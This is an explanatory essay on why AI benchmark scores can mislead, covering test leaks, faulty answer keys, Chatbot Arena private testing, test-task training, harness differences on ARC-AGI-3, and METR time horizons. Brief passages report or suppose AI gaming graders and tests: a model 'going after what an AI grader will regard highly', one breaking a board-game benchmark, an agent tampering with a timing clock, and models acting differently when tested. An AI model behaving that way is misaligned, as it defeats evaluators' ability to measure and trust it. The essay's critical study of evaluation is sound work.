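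GSM1k directly tests how much the cramming matters. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned its 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from AI, to match GSM8K, the popular set of school word problems. They checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models that could not have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

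Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost few or none. Because the losses were uneven, a model could fall behind rivals it had beaten on GSM8K, whereas the ranking on ImageNet had held. Even the models with the most inflated scores still had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

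Zhang and colleagues also found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which fits partial memorisation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of that model's training data alone, so the researchers lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has seen the answers.

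Evidence from programming tests is less reassuring. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on the tests HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on those least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. This comparison probably overstates the effect of leaks, because problems of a type common on the web may also be easier.

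Findings about particular language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models and estimated that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared by September 2026, mostly because newer models no longer made the same mistakes. GSM1k's list of models with inflated scores is therefore out of date, although its method still works.

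Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that people have been writing about online for nearly a decade. It won 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. That setting is easier than the original's (top human players win an estimated 95% of runs there and 85% in the original), so the higher win rate doesn't show that fresh material helps. But a model that depended on remembered advice about the original should have struggled with the sequel.

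### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of original and very hard mathematics problems, nearly all secret, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a faulty grading program had rejected correct answers to one of them from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch then carried out a wider review, using AI models to help look for mistakes. By May, it had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the 12 June revision addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

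GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 73% after the corrections, so the original score had understated its performance by about half. The ranking of models stayed similar. Removing bad problems explains only a little of the rise. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch removed from Tier 4, dropping them would have raised its score to only about 41%. Most of the remaining rise presumably came from problems that the model could solve once the statement was corrected, or had already solved but got no credit for because the listed answer was wrong.

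*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier, which works out to 40 of its 41 secret problems, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. On the old version, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors, scores might well have levelled off somewhere above 60%, and people could easily have mistaken that for a limit of AI.

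Errors in a test tend to be concentrated in the questions that models fail. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 answer keys without showing it the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, checked every complaint, and a question was flagged only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The audit flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and none of the 60 sampled questions that all twelve had solved, so more than half of the questions that seemed hardest were probably faulty. The researchers have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can check them. Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only where two DeepSeek models had been tied.

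Rankings do not always hold up this well. Stanford University (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place when researchers corrected one benchmark. They looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, had a language model screen them, and passed the suspect ones to human experts. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that, across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions this method ranked as most suspect were flawed. A correction does not change the ranking when the flawed questions lower all models' scores about equally, as they did in the medical study. It can change the ranking when scores are close, or when the flaws affect some models more than others, for example if a grader rejects one model's answer format.

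MMLU is the latest well-known test to be checked for errors. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could determine the correct answer to 63 of these, and the key was wrong on all 63. The models were right on 61. One question asked what happens when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

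Looking for questions where models all disagree with the answer key is a useful way to find wrong keys, but it misses many. Of 85 wrong keys found by an earlier expert review, the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34. Models can also agree against a correct key, because they make similar mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two of its models were both wrong on a test with images, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% for randomly matched questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when eight model answers to the same medical question were unanimous, they were wrong by the key in 13% to 22% of cases on three tests and 79% on a much harder one. Yue and Vance's result is convincing because people then worked through the disputed questions.

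### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests can have both leaks and faulty checks, which do more damage together than either does alone. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a problem that someone reported in it. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It became the standard measure of AI programming. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

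OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. These 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score about 84%. Over the previous six months the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and flaws in the benchmark may well explain part of that slowdown.

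But models were also passing tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to extract task details from three models, one each by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word.

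If a test checks for a requirement that the task description omits, a model working only from the description fails, while one that remembers the fix can pass. A fault that should lower every model's score instead gives an advantage to models that have seen the answers, so the ranking becomes unreliable too. However, OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added, and it still says the test gave a strong signal of progress in its early days. Its evidence is a good reason to retire the test, but it does little to show that all the recorded gains should be dismissed.

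OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some of these passes could come from memory, good guesses, or tests that check too little. Human reviewers named the last of these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

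### Secrecy and saturation

If published questions leak, the obvious remedy is to keep them secret. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied whether secret tests stay useful for longer, as part of an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they compared the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap, SE:

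saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart and close to 0 when they are well separated. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level the researchers call high saturation.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating, the researchers treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. For a test of 400 questions with top scores of 90% and 86%, their formula gives an index of 0.86, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.05. The index sorts benchmarks into five bands, and only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band when the researchers used the ordinary standard error, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The study also found that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly because the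 formula gives tests with more questions a smaller standard error. Age was the other consistent predictor. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they warn test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, however, so they could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Their warning is still reasonable, because secrecy keeps models from memorising the answers but doesn't stop them from improving or stop developers from training on similar questions. FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months with nearly all its problems unpublished, although OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, according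 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation is good news if the test is valid and the models have mastered the task, so a secret test that saturates may have worked as intended.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. Yue and Vance could find MMLU's mistakes because anyone can download MMLU, whereas FrontierMath's mistakes weren't found until Epoch did its own review. As a compromise, GSM1k's makers kept the problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025, or sooner if the best open models passed 95%.

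Test makers can also keep changing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly and rotating hidden subsets. In one ambitious version, people write new questions meant to make the current models fail, developers retrain the models on those questions, and the process repeats. Hardt's group has proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

### Independent audits

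In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. In a batch of results later that month, Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Four more did not provide enough information for a verdict, although people were presumably already citing scores on them. Epoch is independent of most of the tests it reviews, but it also builds benchmarks, and its experience with FrontierMath shows that expert authors can miss a great many of their own mistakes.

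Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish the evidence alongside each score, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, what its makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Companies would have to meet the same standard for their internal tests.

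The second score is probably the most useful item on this list, because it would show directly whether a lead or a gain depends on bad questions. It requires auditors to say which questions are bad. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published the conclusions of both its audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't recalculate the old scores without the broken tasks.

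## Can a score rise without the ability rising?

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", the original form of Goodhart's law. He had monetary policy in mind, but the warning applies to any measure that someone has a reason to influence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of an AI leaderboard, quotes it.

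A test score is a good guide to ability as long as ability is the main thing that affects it. But developers can raise a score in other ways, even if no question has leaked. They can test many versions of a model and publish the luckiest result, train the model heavily on the kind of question in the test, or adjust the test set-up until the model does well. The model may also learn to produce answers that the grader favours or wrongly accepts. Some of these only inflate the score, while others also produce some real ability.

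### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Because visitors keep writing new prompts, there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. By early 2025 the Arena had become the default way to compare chatbots.

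Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

If A's strength is three times B's, A should win 75% of their battles. The Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and it can rank two models that never met if a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published scores use a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a model with score R has strength 10^(R/400). Voters should prefer the leader 64% of the time if it is 100 points ahead, and 53% of the time if it is 20 points ahead.

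The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample and that the contest stays the same, and neither is quite true. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the Arena before the change keeps a score based on the old mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and found that withdrawing one halfway through changed the final ranking. By their count, the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

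### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in April 2025 and used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Its lead authors work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study because a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles.

Their main charge concerns private testing. The Arena let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous names, see their scores, and then choose which one to release. In battles collected between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the company with 27 variants made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon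 Willison recalls in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) that the Llama 4 model that did so well there was not the one Meta released.

Singh and colleagues also object to how the Arena's data is divided. Every battle sends a real user's prompt to the companies whose models are competing, so companies whose models appear more often collect more prompts. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones because visitors repeat themselves and each other. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

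### The luckiest of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. The average of the 27 scores will be about right, but the highest will typically be two standard errors, or about 20 points, too high. The company can publish that score without having improved anything.

Real variants differ in their true scores, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement error is σ, the winner will appear to lead the average variant by about 2√(τ² + σ²) points, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With σ at 10 points, the numbers are as follows.

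| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

In the bottom row, private testing mostly finds the better product, as product testing should. An outsider who sees only the published score can't tell which row applies.

New votes reduce the bias from luck, as new questions do when a team has overused a test. If the published score pools n₀ votes from the private test with n₁ votes cast after the company made its choice, the bias shrinks to roughly n₀/(n₀ + n₁) of its original size. With 2,000 private votes, a 20-point bias falls to about 10 points after 2,000 new votes and about 2 points after 18,000. The Arena could also remove the bias at once by discarding the private votes, but the score would be noisier for the first few days.

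Cohere's researchers tried the strategy on a small scale. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputes most of the charges.

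| Charge, as the Arena describes it | The Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real boost is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes shrink it to zero |
| Identical copies can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
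| Big laboratories get preferential treatment | Any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. Cohere tested 9 models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy on private tests was unstated | The policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Open models make up only 8.8% | The figure is 40.9% once open-weight models such as Llama count |
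| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, and not the Arena |

The Arena also explains that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way.

The Arena has the better case on the size of the boost. The best of 50 equally good variants typically scores 2.25 standard errors above its true level, so an 11-point boost implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The critics' summary gives a boost of about 100 points from 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants can't produce a smaller boost. Still, 11 points can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard, as the four models between Cohere's identical entries show.

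The Arena is also right that the difference between those two entries could be due to chance. But this is a poor defence, because a company that enters many variants and keeps the best can use such chance differences to raise its score.

The dispute over open models is mostly about labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, and the total of 38.6% is close to the Arena's own figure. In the same reply, the Arena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not.

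In its first public responses, the Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed, because the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release. He wanted a footnote beside each top model listing how many variants its maker had tried and the scores of those it dropped. The Arena offered a weaker measure. If a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the winner's score will be labeled "provisional" until the model collects 2,000 new votes. This would halve the bias in the example above, assuming 2,000 earlier votes, but readers still wouldn't learn how many variants the company had tried.

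### Practising for the test

Singh and colleagues tested how training on Arena data affects results on ArenaHard. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to the ArenaHard prompts with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

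Training on data that resembled the test raised the score by 26 points (112% in relative terms) but brought no gain on MMLU. The Arena's objection is still fair, because nobody cast a vote in this experiment. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but Goodhart's law gives good reason to doubt that the correlation would hold after this kind of training. MMLU is also a narrow check on what else improved. A model that has learned to answer everyday requests more helpfully might be much more useful without knowing any more college chemistry.

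In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of what tasks the tests will include. For example, a developer who knows that MMLU is multiple-choice might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. The added questions need not include any from MMLU, so this isn't contamination, and the researchers don't regard it as cheating.

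They compared more than 50 open models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computation in training, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and their advantage on GSM8K was more than twice as large. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared when the researchers applied Hardt's remedy and gave every model equal practice, with multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, so the original gap was weak evidence that developers had learned to get more ability out of each unit of computation.

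After the adjustment, the remaining differences between models came mostly from scale, and models trained with more computation still did better. But three model families that had seemed to differ in quality (Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5) now did about equally well for the computation used to train them. On these two tests, then, the apparent gains in efficiency came largely from practice.

A model that has practised arithmetic problems really is better at them, and someone who needs them solved should prefer it. The adjusted score is more useful for deciding which model has more potential, or whether a new training method is better in general. Outsiders can't easily apply the adjustment to today's leading models, because it means retraining each one and most of their developers keep the parameters secret.

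### Pleasing the grader

The Arena's visitors grade the answers, and Willison notes that they tend to prefer bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A variant that formats its answers this way really is better at winning votes, so new votes will confirm its lead, and it would belong in the "real part" column of the table above. This weakens the Arena's argument that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements", because the improvement may be in presentation. Rewarding presentation is reasonable in a measure of what people like, and clear formatting has some value of its own, but it becomes a problem when readers take the ranking as evidence of which model reasons best.

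Automated graders have weaknesses too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This was his impression, not an experimental result. A month earlier, Stewart reported that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had found "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

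Agents have more chances than chatbots to raise a score without doing the task as intended, because they can act on the software around them. An agent told to make a program run faster might instead tamper with the clock that times it, if that is easier. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, so evaluators have to check how the model got its score as well as the score itself. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

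### One model, two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 100% and 70.3%. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, both are correct, and the difference comes from the test set-up.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it keeps. The adapted set-up uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

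OpenAI had argued for those features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official set-up. After each action the model lost the reasoning behind it, and once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too. With reasoning preserved and summaries switched on, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's products normally use both settings, so the company considers the second figure closer to real use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

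| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal gives the standard scores for the last three models. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and presumably reflects an adapted run, since it is far above the model's standard score. If so, the ranking depends on the set-up, with Anthropic's model leading OpenAI's by 11 points in the standard one and trailing it by 2 in the adapted one.

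The 100% score is the better guide to whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability requires reliable success under some suitable set of conditions, and letting a model remember its own plans is hardly improper help. The standard score is better for comparing models without the memory software each company supplies. That comparison isn't perfectly neutral, though, because losing its earlier reasoning will hurt a model more if its developers trained it to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize accepts in its testing policy that the two set-ups "answer different evaluation questions" and labels the results accordingly.

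Claims of progress on ARC-AGI-3 have sometimes compared scores from the two different set-ups. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. TNW did the same in its launch coverage, as it later acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over a model from the same year.

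A set-up can be tailored much more closely than this. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-built software, scored 97.1% on a game the software was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, most of the relevant intelligence came from the people who wrote the software. Retained reasoning and summaries, by contrast, contain no hints about any particular game, and the adapted runs used games that ARC Prize does not publish. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of about 30 points therefore seems to come from removing a handicap, although a score that depends on good memory software measures the whole system, not the model alone.

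Adjusting the set-up can also become another way to pick the best of many results. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. This could have raised the ARC-AGI-3 results only slightly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's adapted scores at the four highest-effort settings ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, so choosing the best of them added at most 1.5 percentage points.

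TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five other metrics had changed after publication, though OpenAI later reversed some of the changes. The published rate of made-up answers for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, set-up and grading are still changing. He suggested that companies should have to say what they changed when they revise a published score.

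## How much of a progress curve comes from the choice of metric?

The shape of a progress curve depends on how testers score answers and draw the axes, even when every model takes the test under the same set-up. The same improvement can look sudden, steady or negligible. Researchers first argued about this at length while debating whether language models acquire some abilities all at once.

### Emergent abilities

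In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, when their scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted those scores by extrapolating from the smaller models, which raised the question of what other abilities might appear in even larger models.

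A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the jumps appear under all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer. The probability a model assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word) rises smoothly as models grow.

Arithmetic alone can produce such a jump. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table also shows the probability for a 100-token answer.

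| Per-token accuracy | All 10 tokens correct | All 100 tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Per-token accuracy rises gradually, while success on the long answer stays near zero and then jumps to 37%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the jump looks even more abrupt if a chart includes only a few model sizes, because widely spaced points make a steep curve look like a break. The exact figures would differ for real models because their errors are not independent.

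Exact match is often the right metric, because an account number with one wrong digit is useless and a program with one wrong character may not run. People can use it to track when models become useful for such work, and use per-token accuracy for advance warning.

Some jumps also seem to remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) object that the smooth metrics can improve when the ability does not. One such metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options (lower is better). On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A will average 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

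Du and colleagues also changed the horizontal axis to pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, and found that abilities appear once the loss falls to a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". So a jump on a chart is weak evidence of a jump in the model's ability, but Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument does not rule one out. Researchers have to check each task with more than one metric, including one that reflects whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

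### How METR measures a time horizon

A different problem with percentage scores is that their curves flatten once the test is saturated. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), has no upper limit in principle because it is expressed as a task length.

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models, and times them. They typically make about four attempts at each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

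The version of January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s × log₂(h/t).

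Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

Choosing a 50% success rate as the threshold greatly affects the headline figure. If s is 0.7, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. A model with an 8-hour horizon at 50% then has odds of about 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 2-hour task. Its horizon is about 2 hours at 80% success, 54 minutes at 90% and only 5 minutes at 99%.

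If every model had the same slope, raising the success threshold would shrink all the horizons by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80%, but individual models can differ more. GPT-5's horizons at launch were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Claude Opus 4.6 later got about 12 hours at 50% but only a little over an hour at 80%. Its horizon is therefore about five times GPT-5's at 50% but less than three times at 80%, though METR also revised its tasks between the two measurements.

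METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it gives no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A horizon can also show an improvement that an accuracy score would hide. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, considers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The calculation resembles the one for the ten-token answer. If an agent makes a fatal error on 2% of steps, it has an even chance of completing 34 steps. That number rises to 69 with a 1% error rate and 138 with a 0.5% error rate. The horizon doubles twice while accuracy per step rises from 98% to 99.5%, which would look like a plateau on most charts.

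Real tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

### Estimates and revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the original set of 170 tasks, removed or repaired faulty ones, and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

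| Model | Original estimate | Revised estimate | Interval for revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The trend got steeper because estimates for old models fell and estimates for recent ones rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this to new tasks that probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

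The starting date matters even more. On the revised tasks, the horizon doubles every 196 days if the trend is measured from 2019 (using the original estimates for the oldest models), every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. Opus 4.5's horizon is roughly five hours, so the same chart can be used to forecast a horizon of about 19, 37 or 92 hours a year later.

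METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting, a leftover penalty term that made the slopes too shallow. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Around the same time, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

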